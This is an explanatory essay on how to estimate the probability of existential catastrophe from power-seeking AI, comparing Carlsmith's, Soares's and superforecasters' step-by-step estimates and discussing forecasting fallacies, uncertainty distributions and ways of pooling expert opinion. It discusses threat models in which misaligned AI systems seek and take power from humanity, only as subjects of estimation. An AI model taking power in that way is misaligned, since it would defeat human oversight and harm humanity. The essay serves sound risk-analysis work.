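The overall figures suggest that superforecasters are less worried about AI than Carlsmith, and the steps show where they disagree. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that people would have the means and motive to build dangerous systems, and that safe ones would be much harder to build. Multiplying their medians for those three steps gives 42%, twice his 21%. For the later steps, the product of their medians is 0.5%, against his 25%. Persuading them that advanced AI will arrive soon, or that making it safe is difficult, would therefore hardly change their overall estimate. For it to rise much, they would have to become less confident that people could contain the damage.

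The forecasters also doubted that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, giving it a median probability of 40% compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Carlsmith thinks this is largely a moral question, so he sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on it. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because using his figure raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

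### Stories that sound too likely

Estimating each step separately also helps prevent the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it in 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension. The second figure should not have been higher, because a suspension occurs in every case where both events do. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason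 for it.

As a group, the AI researchers seem to have made the same error by giving extinction a higher probability when the question named a cause. A story about AI takeover can easily mislead readers in this way, since each extra detail makes it more vivid but less likely. Breaking the story into steps forces its author to ask how likely each detail is.

### Do people estimate better in parts?

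Most of the experimental evidence comes from questions whose answers researchers could look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. They concluded that breaking a question into parts usually improved accuracy, especially when people knew little about the answer.

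MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that it can also do harm. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate ten quantities either directly or in parts. They measured error as a ratio, so an answer ten times too high and an answer ten times too low both scored 10. These are six of their ten results:

| Quantity | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
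| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating in parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities that ran into the millions and reduced it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large.

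The researchers think breaking an estimate into steps helps because people have little feeling for very large numbers and do better when they can avoid them. They expected the same to be true of very small numbers, such as one in 10 million. If so, the method may improve extinction estimates, but the experiment included no small probabilities, and nobody can check an extinction estimate against a known answer.

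MacGregor and Armstrong also say the method should work only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't all point the same way. People were as uncertain about the parts of the Argentine question as about the total, so splitting it only added chances to go wrong. Multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high makes the answer 44% too high, and multiplying six steps that are each 20% too low gives about a quarter of the right answer. Errors about AI could easily all point the same way. Someone who trusts governments too much will underestimate the chance that dangerous systems come into use, that they do serious damage, and that nobody manages to stop them.

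### Seventy-seven per cent

Carlsmith also wrote a shorter, three-step version of his argument to check whether the number of steps had affected his answer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, assigned his own probabilities to it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021).

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
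|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones take power on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Most of this gap comes from different beliefs about the world. Soares doubts there will be a trillion-dollar warning, because an AI able to do that much damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that if an AI killed 50 million people before it was stopped, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres. Thorstad, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave an estimate of 0.00002%, almost four million times lower than Soares's, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

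But Soares also objected to the method. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so the final estimate for *n* steps will be near 1 in 2^*n*, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

Carlsmith's estimate stayed at about 5% when he halved the number of steps, but this is only weak evidence against this suspicion, because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. Soares also tried the six-step version and got 69%, somewhat lower than his 77%. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully avoided the problem, even though he knew about it.

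### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a Facebook post in March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Soares had in mind the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump would have to get through and given him a 50% chance at each. By the time of Yudkowsky's post, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chances at 74%.

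A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event then happens. Yudkowsky accepted that Trump's success was a surprise, but he criticised the probabilities given to the later stages. He blamed such errors on three habits: treating steps as necessary when they aren't, avoiding extreme probabilities, and failing to revise later estimates in light of the earlier steps. These habits need different remedies, and someone can avoid one without avoiding the others.

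### Steps that aren't necessary

The chain rule gives the probability that every listed step happens. An outcome is more likely than that if it can also come about in other ways. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's post, points out that Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand.

Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is strictly a lower bound. For instance, somebody without a strong commercial incentive might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In his reply to Soares, he said that nearly every story of AI taking power includes his main steps, and that the exceptions don't make up anything like half the risk. This seems right for the steps about damage and loss of control, which are close to being part of what "taking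 power" means, but it is less clear for the step about incentives.

A similar dispute followed a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five steps to estimate a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control through misaligned AI. Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, objected that the steps left out people who use an obedient AI to kill everyone, and humans who lose influence gradually without any takeover. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from deliberate misuse separately, at 8%. The 2.6% therefore doesn't cover the total risk from AI, but that doesn't make it wrong as an answer to the narrower question. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters usually combine the two structures, so one route may need two things to go wrong together while another needs only one.

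### Avoiding extreme numbers

Once Trump had passed four of Silver's stages, the markets' 74% corresponded to roughly a 90% chance that he would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then survive the convention. Yudkowsky observed that these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. People who have read about overconfidence learn to avoid saying 95%. But if an event with a true probability of 74% is split into six equally likely steps, the probability of each step is about 95%, so a cautious person who says 80% for each will get 26% for the whole event.

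A reader of the reviews of Carlsmith's report pointed out that leaving a step out has the same effect as giving it 100%, so a probability close to 100% should be no more controversial than omitting the step. One could add a condition such as "and the laws of physics haven't destroyed the universe first" to any forecast. Ten such conditions, each given 99%, would lower the final estimate by about a tenth for no reason.

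This sort of caution can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on who writes the list of steps. Harms imagined someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. The person knows nothing in particular about 2093, so they give survival in that year a reasonable-sounding 99%, and do the same for every other year. Over a century, these estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

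Soares suggested checking such an estimate by also listing the requirements for the opposite outcome. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone trying to be modest could give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. These are not Soares's own estimates. But if the same person also accepted Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, their probabilities for the two outcomes would add up to 27.5% instead of about 100%. Carlsmith objected that survival doesn't strictly need all three things, since a competent research community isn't essential if the problem is easy enough. He is right about that list, but the low total still shows that at least one of the two lists contains unnecessary steps or badly chosen numbers.

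Silver's forecast fails a version of the same test. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* points out that the other candidates faced difficulties too. If each of the 17 main candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%. The total should have been close to 100%, because the party was going to nominate someone.

### Failing to learn from the earlier steps

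The hardest habit to correct is failing to update the probabilities of later steps when an earlier one happens, because the earlier step is evidence about what kind of world we live in. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* likewise faults Silver for neglecting how the stages depended on one another. If Trump survived months of hostile attention, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and would also do better at collecting delegates.

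For example, suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Each step has a 90% chance in a fragile world and a 10% chance in a robust one, and the steps are independent within either world. Before anything happens, each step's average chance across the two worlds is 50%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

The right answer is the average over the two worlds:

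½ × 0.9^6 + ½ × 0.1^6 = ½ × 0.531441 + ½ × 0.000001 ≈ 27%

This is 17 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the fragile world, where the catastrophe is slightly more likely than not. The chain rule gives the same answer if we put the correct conditional probabilities into it:

| Step | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
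| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 90.0% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 90.0% |

Once the first step happens, a fragile world is nine times as likely as a robust one. Someone who gives the first step a 50% chance therefore has to give the second 82% and the third 89%, assuming each time that the earlier steps have happened. Few people would do this by intuition, especially when they are only imagining that the first step has happened. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds far less in response to an imagined surprise than to a real one.

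The example is extreme because one hidden fact governs all six steps. Carlsmith doubts that the steps to an AI catastrophe are so closely tied. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon somebody builds it or how well governments respond. But he did find some links between steps plausible. After reading Soares's comments, he said he was thinking of raising his 40% for humanity losing power, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do much more.

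One step can also make later steps less likely. If a huge disaster frightened governments into banning dangerous AI, it would lower the chance of humanity losing power, and someone who ignored this would overestimate the risk. But failing to update on earlier steps leads to an underestimate whenever the same underlying weakness makes every step more likely.

### The defence of multiplying

The chain rule itself is a theorem, and it gives the right answer for both the fragile and robust worlds when its numbers are right. Yudkowsky nevertheless recommended never reasoning this way, which goes too far. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended his own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Yudkowsky had called that estimate "absolutely ridiculous".

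Kaufman had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he thought it unlikely that reviving him as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He admitted that it is really hard to imagine several surprises and then think as if they had happened. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example of what Kaufman might have missed. If cryonics companies did keep people frozen for generations, which Kaufman considered unlikely, it would most likely be because cryonics had become popular, and many more people would then be working on how to revive the frozen.

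Carlsmith argued in defence that some stories really do have many parts. The chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you is tiny, and multiplying is the right way to show it. Reducing a long argument to one or two steps can hide how much it assumes. Bentham's Bulldog said much the same, and added that he had explicitly assumed the failure of each earlier safeguard. Harms answered that saying this doesn't guarantee that he did it. Both are right, so to refute an estimate, a critic has to do more than call it an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, and must also say which step is unnecessary or which conditional probability is too low.

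### How splitting can inflate an estimate

Listing alternative routes to disaster raises the estimate, whereas listing required steps lowers it. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Someone who finds it hard to go below 5% for anything can therefore reach a high total just by thinking of more routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point, and Soares agrees about the arithmetic: six routes at 50% each give a 63 in 64 chance of disaster.

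Psychologists studied this effect long before anyone applied it to AI. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American's death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages added up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes".

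People also overlook causes that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to set out the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. One group's tree had six kinds of cause, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and a branch for "all other problems", to which they attributed 7.8% of failures. Another group's tree left out three of the six causes. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed 46.8% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

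Both effects apply to extinction estimates. A list of ways AI could kill everyone can push the total too high because each item sounds plausible by itself, while a short list can make it too low because people allow too little for the routes it omits. The same applies to lists of ways humanity could be saved. Kaufman's first attempt at the cryonics estimate included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He noticed this only when someone pointed it out, and removed most of it in a later version.

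### When steps help

Kaufman's best example of the method working is online sales. If 5% of a website's visitors put something in their basket, and 40% of those people pay, the site sells to 2% of its visitors. The company has measured both rates on thousands of people and can compare the 2% with its actual sales. The 40% is measured only among people who put something in their basket, and nobody can pay without doing that first. A forecaster who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its best forecasters split questions up all the time. They worked on short-run questions, so they would have learned from the results if they habitually multiplied badly.

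Estimates of AI takeover have few of these advantages. Carlsmith's steps make the question clearer, but most of them are no easier to judge than the whole, and no one has measured how often any of them happens. A forecaster can also estimate the total directly and see whether the two answers agree. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, was surprised that his numbers for the steps implied only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. They also estimated a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from AI out of human control. Multiplying those gives 2.4%, which is higher than 1% partly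 because the deadline is 130 years later.

When the answers disagree, neither is automatically better, because the direct guess may come from a vivid story and the product from six cautious numbers. The forecaster has to go back and find the step whose probability seems wrong, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith suggested adding a separate step for whatever links the others. In the example with two worlds, the forecaster would first estimate the chance that the world is fragile (50%), then the chance of a catastrophe if it is (53%) and if it isn't (almost zero). The forecaster then no longer has to work out how much each step should change their mind about the next.

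For AI, the shared cause might be how quickly the systems improve, or how competently governments react. People could use evidence to argue about either, and some of it will arrive before 2070. Until then, Carlsmith's steps are more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating a probability. They show that Soares and the superforecasters both think safe AI will probably be much harder to build than unsafe AI, but disagree about whether anyone could stop the unsafe kind.

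## What happens when the probability of each step is itself uncertain?

Carlsmith gave each step a single probability, or point estimate, such as 40% for humanity losing power once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who could see how the next twenty years of safety research turn out might say 5% or 90% instead. A distribution can represent this uncertainty by listing the probabilities a better-informed judge might give and weighting each by how likely the judge is to give it.

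Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease. After tomorrow's scan, a better-informed doctor will say either 1% or 91%, and the first doctor thinks there is a 90% chance that the answer will be 1%. The mean of tomorrow's possible answers is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%, as it has to be if the first doctor's credences are coherent. The median is 1%. If the first doctor has to decide on treatment today, the right number to use is 10%, even though tomorrow's answer will probably be 1%.

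### Six uncertain steps

Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and a better-informed judge might assign each step any probability from 1% to 100%. These possible values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1% and 10% is as likely as one between 10% and 100%. Suppose also that knowing the judge's probability for one step would not help you predict the judge's probabilities for the others.

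The median answer for a single step is 10%. The mean is (1 − 0.01)/ln(100), or 21.5%, because answers in the upper half of the range are so much larger. Multiplying six steps turns this modest difference into a huge one:

| | One step | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mean | 21.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |

A few unusually high products pull the mean up. Only about 1.6% of the products are above one in a thousand, but they account for nearly three-quarters of the mean.

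A decision based on expected value requires the mean probability. Out of a million separate dangers of this kind, about 99 would happen, but someone relying on the median would expect one. If each would do £10 billion of damage, removing one is worth about £1 million, whereas using the median would give a value of £10,000.

So a person who writes 10% for every step, because it is the middle of the range, gets an answer about a hundred times too low. If the uncertainties are independent, writing 21.5% for every step gives the right answer without using distributions.

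### The empty galaxy

Distributions matter more when the question isn't about a single event. The best-known case is the Fermi paradox, which the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950 when he asked why nobody had seen any sign of aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. People usually approach it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a point estimate for each factor.

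"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine made-up factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising around a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then be expected to have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44. But drawing the nine factors at random, over and over, gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time.

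The average number of civilisations is 100 whether the nine factors are treated as point estimates or as uncertain. But point estimates don't account for all the stars sharing the same factors. If a few of the factors happen to be very small, life arises around none of the 100 billion stars.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this for the real equation in two ways. They repeatedly drew one published estimate for each factor at random and multiplied the estimates together. They also did the same with their own range for each factor, based on what scientists know.

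| | Published estimates, recombined | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Their own ranges are also judgements. The range for how readily life begins has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and it accounts for most of the result. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, it leaves a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Someone who thinks biologists know much more than that about the origin of life can reject the 52%, but would have to defend a far narrower range.

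The result also means that our failure to detect other civilisations is very weak evidence about how long humanity will last. One explanation for that failure is that civilisations destroy themselves before anyone can detect them, which would be a bad sign for ours. But Sandberg and colleagues found that the lack of detections mainly lowers the estimate of how often life begins, by a factor of between seven and 10^37, depending on what one counts as a search. It lowers the estimated median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of about two at most.

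### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied the same method to AI. It was written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people build human-level AI. The foundation said it would change direction if its estimate fell below 3%. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps much like Carlsmith's, leaving out whether anyone builds such AI. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave 18.7%.

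Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

The products are so often low because high answers to the other steps can't make up for one low answer. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether 1.6% is the right summary.

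Bates got this figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 products. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The ordinary mean of the same products was 9.65%. One reader pointed out that this mean can be calculated without a simulation, since the mean of a product of independent draws is the product of their means. Multiplying the ordinary mean answers for the six steps gives 9.74%.

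Another reader used two coins to show why the choice of average matters. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you have no idea which. You win if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean, 25%, is clearly right because, from your point of view, each coin is equally likely to land either way. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If a win pays £80 and a loss costs £20, the bet is worth £5 on average, but someone using the 9% would turn it down.

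The 1.6% also conflicts with Bates's simulation. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall chance of catastrophe.

The comparison with aliens fails here. The mean number of civilisations doesn't answer Fermi's question, because an average of 100 is compatible with a large chance of none. But a catastrophe caused by AI is a single event, and the probability of a single event is the mean of its possible probabilities.

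Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and argued in the essay that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In the discussion, Bates gave the example of someone who buys a house and then learns that houses wired by one bad local electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, while other houses have a 1% chance. The owner should find out who did the wiring before doing anything expensive. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the spread reflects a fact that people could discover.

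### Does disagreement measure uncertainty?

A spread of survey answers may not correspond to any such fact. Everyone in the survey could answer 50% for some step, but for different reasons. Some might think it really is a toss-up. Others might think that AI is either easy or nearly impossible to control, and that a few years of research will show which. The second group thinks two very different kinds of world are possible, but the simulation would show no spread, because it only measures how much people's answers differ.

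Survey answers can also show too much spread. A careless answer of 1% adds a batch of low-risk worlds even if nothing about AI supports it. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few people's very low answers produced most of the headline result. Bates accepted that the survey strictly measured the beliefs of a community of people interested in AI, and that it was informative about AI only if their collective judgement was good.

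Combining different people's answers to different steps can also make the overall estimate too low. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we mix their answers at random, only two of the 64 possible combinations match what either person believes, and the mean of the 64 products is 2.6%. Mixing treats whoever is right about one step as no more likely than the other person to be right about the next. It seems more likely that the two see the whole subject differently, in which case whoever is right about one step is probably right about most of them.

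In the earlier six-step example, if a single unknown fact set all six probabilities to the same value, the median product would still be one in a million, but the mean would rise from about one in 10,000 to 3.6%.

Bates tested this after a reader suggested multiplying each person's own six answers together.

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
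| Ordinary mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

Bates thought the difference was too small to undermine an argument about orders of magnitude, which is fair for the geometric mean. But a funder weighing costs against benefits needs the ordinary mean, and keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles it to 17.3%, slightly above the 15% that the Future Fund started with. Analyzed this way, the survey gives the foundation no reason to lower its estimate.

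### Turning five numbers into one

The same choice of average comes up whenever several people estimate the same risk. Suppose five experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. To get the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and convert the result *o* back to a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). The table also shows what happens if one expert gives a different answer.

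| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10.2% | 1% | 0.59% |
| Lowest becomes one in a billion | 10.2% | 1% | 0.094% |
| Middle becomes 5% | 11.0% | 5% | 0.82% |
| Highest becomes 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.99% |

The three methods give answers that differ by up to a factor of 17, even though they use the same five opinions. The two highest estimates almost entirely determine the mean. The median limits the effect of careless answers, but it also discards what a well-informed outlier knows. The geometric mean depends on every estimate, but a single expert can lower it as far as they like by giving a small enough number.

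*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the mean is right when one of the experts has used all the available information and you can't tell which one. It also notes that the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Rescaling the numbers to total 100% makes the answer for one outcome depend on whether anybody asked about the other two.

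A reader answered with a lottery example. Nine people say that a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric method gives about one in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth. We know the tenth person is wrong because we know how lotteries work, but people disagree about whose estimates of AI catastrophe are wrong.

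The geometric method assumes that an extreme number usually has strong evidence behind it. It also has the advantage that if all five experts agree that a discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too, so you get the same result whether you combine the estimates before or after the discovery. The mean lacks this property when its weights are fixed, but its defenders reply that the weights should shift toward the experts who had expected the discovery, because they have earned more trust.

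The geometric method tends to do better on ordinary questions. It had a Brier score of 0.116 on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, notes that it often outperforms the mean, although people use the mean far more. These are small differences on questions with known answers, and they don't show which method is best for risks of one in a thousand or less.

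Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, proved that each proper scoring rule has a matching way of combining forecasts. When two experts say 10% and 50% and you copy one of them at random, your expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Forecasting the mean, 30%, cuts the penalty by 0.04 in both cases, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast with the best guarantee is 25%, which comes from taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01% than the Brier score is, so people who care about that difference have a reason to prefer the geometric method when they want a good score.

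However, the estimate that scores well may not be the right one for making a decision. Suppose preventing the catastrophe is worth £10 billion if it would otherwise happen, and each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. Prevention is then worth £1.02 billion on average, which is £10 billion multiplied by the experts' mean estimate of 10.2%. One also has to average the quantity that the decision depends on. Suppose that quantity is humanity's chance of lasting 500 years, and one expert puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1% while another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of lasting 500 years is then either 0.7% or 95%, with a mean of 48%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 0.505%, which implies a chance of only 8%.

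The mean, the median and the geometric mean don't account for whether the experts' evidence overlaps. If two experts start at 50%, find separate pieces of evidence, and both move to 25%, their combined evidence implies a probability of 10%. If they start at 10% and both move up to 25%, it implies 50%. All three methods give 25% in both cases. For AI, most experts have read the same few arguments, so any adjustment for separate evidence should probably be small, but nobody has measured how much their evidence overlaps.

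In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) conclude that no single method of combining estimates suits every occasion. The mean is the natural starting point for a choice that depends on the chance of one catastrophe, but weighting the experts equally is a strong assumption. It means accepting a one-in-five chance that the expert who said 40% is the one who is right. Someone who puts that chance at 2%, and divides the remaining 98% equally among the other four, gets a combined estimate of 3.5% instead of 10.2%. The weights could be based on how well each expert did on test questions. Without such a test, whoever combines the estimates has to judge the experts, which may be no easier than judging the risk.

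## How much does the chance of a flawed argument change an estimate?

Experts who state their uncertainty about each step of an argument can still be wrong about the whole argument. They may have left out a step, relied on a false theory or made an arithmetic error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this possibility should change a very small probability.

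Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and conclude that its chance is one in a billion. This is really a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a very solid-looking argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the full probability about a thousand times what the scientists reported. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that their argument had been wrong. Likewise, scientists who call a catastrophe impossible have shown only that it can't happen if their argument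 is sound.

The same assumptions would hardly affect an estimate of 10%, which would become 9.99%.

### How often are arguments wrong?

Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

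They identify three ways an argument can fail: its theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may be inadequate, or the calculations may be wrong. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is not strictly correct, but it is good enough for predicting the paths of most asteroids. By the chain rule, if the theory and the model each have a 99% chance of being adequate, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being right, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

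Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's required metric.

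Nobody has good statistics on calculation errors in risk reports, so the paper uses error rates from other fields. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Physicists writing a safety report have more time than nurses and are probably better at arithmetic, but they are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable, so the paper suggests an error rate of one in a thousand for each simple calculation. That seems fair, though many such errors would be too small to affect the conclusion.

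### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many of them more violent, without destroying the Moon or stars. One team used this to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation.

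Their calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The safety case did have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the physicists had ignored survivorship bias. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so fixing the flaw did not make the danger look greater.

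Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, could make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Johnson (2017), describes how the safety case kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate through a process called Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned another study.

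The new study, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, appeared in 2008 and gave three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one failed:

- Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and ordinary matter would have trapped them, so they would already have done their damage.
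- If they lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or grow so fast that they would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

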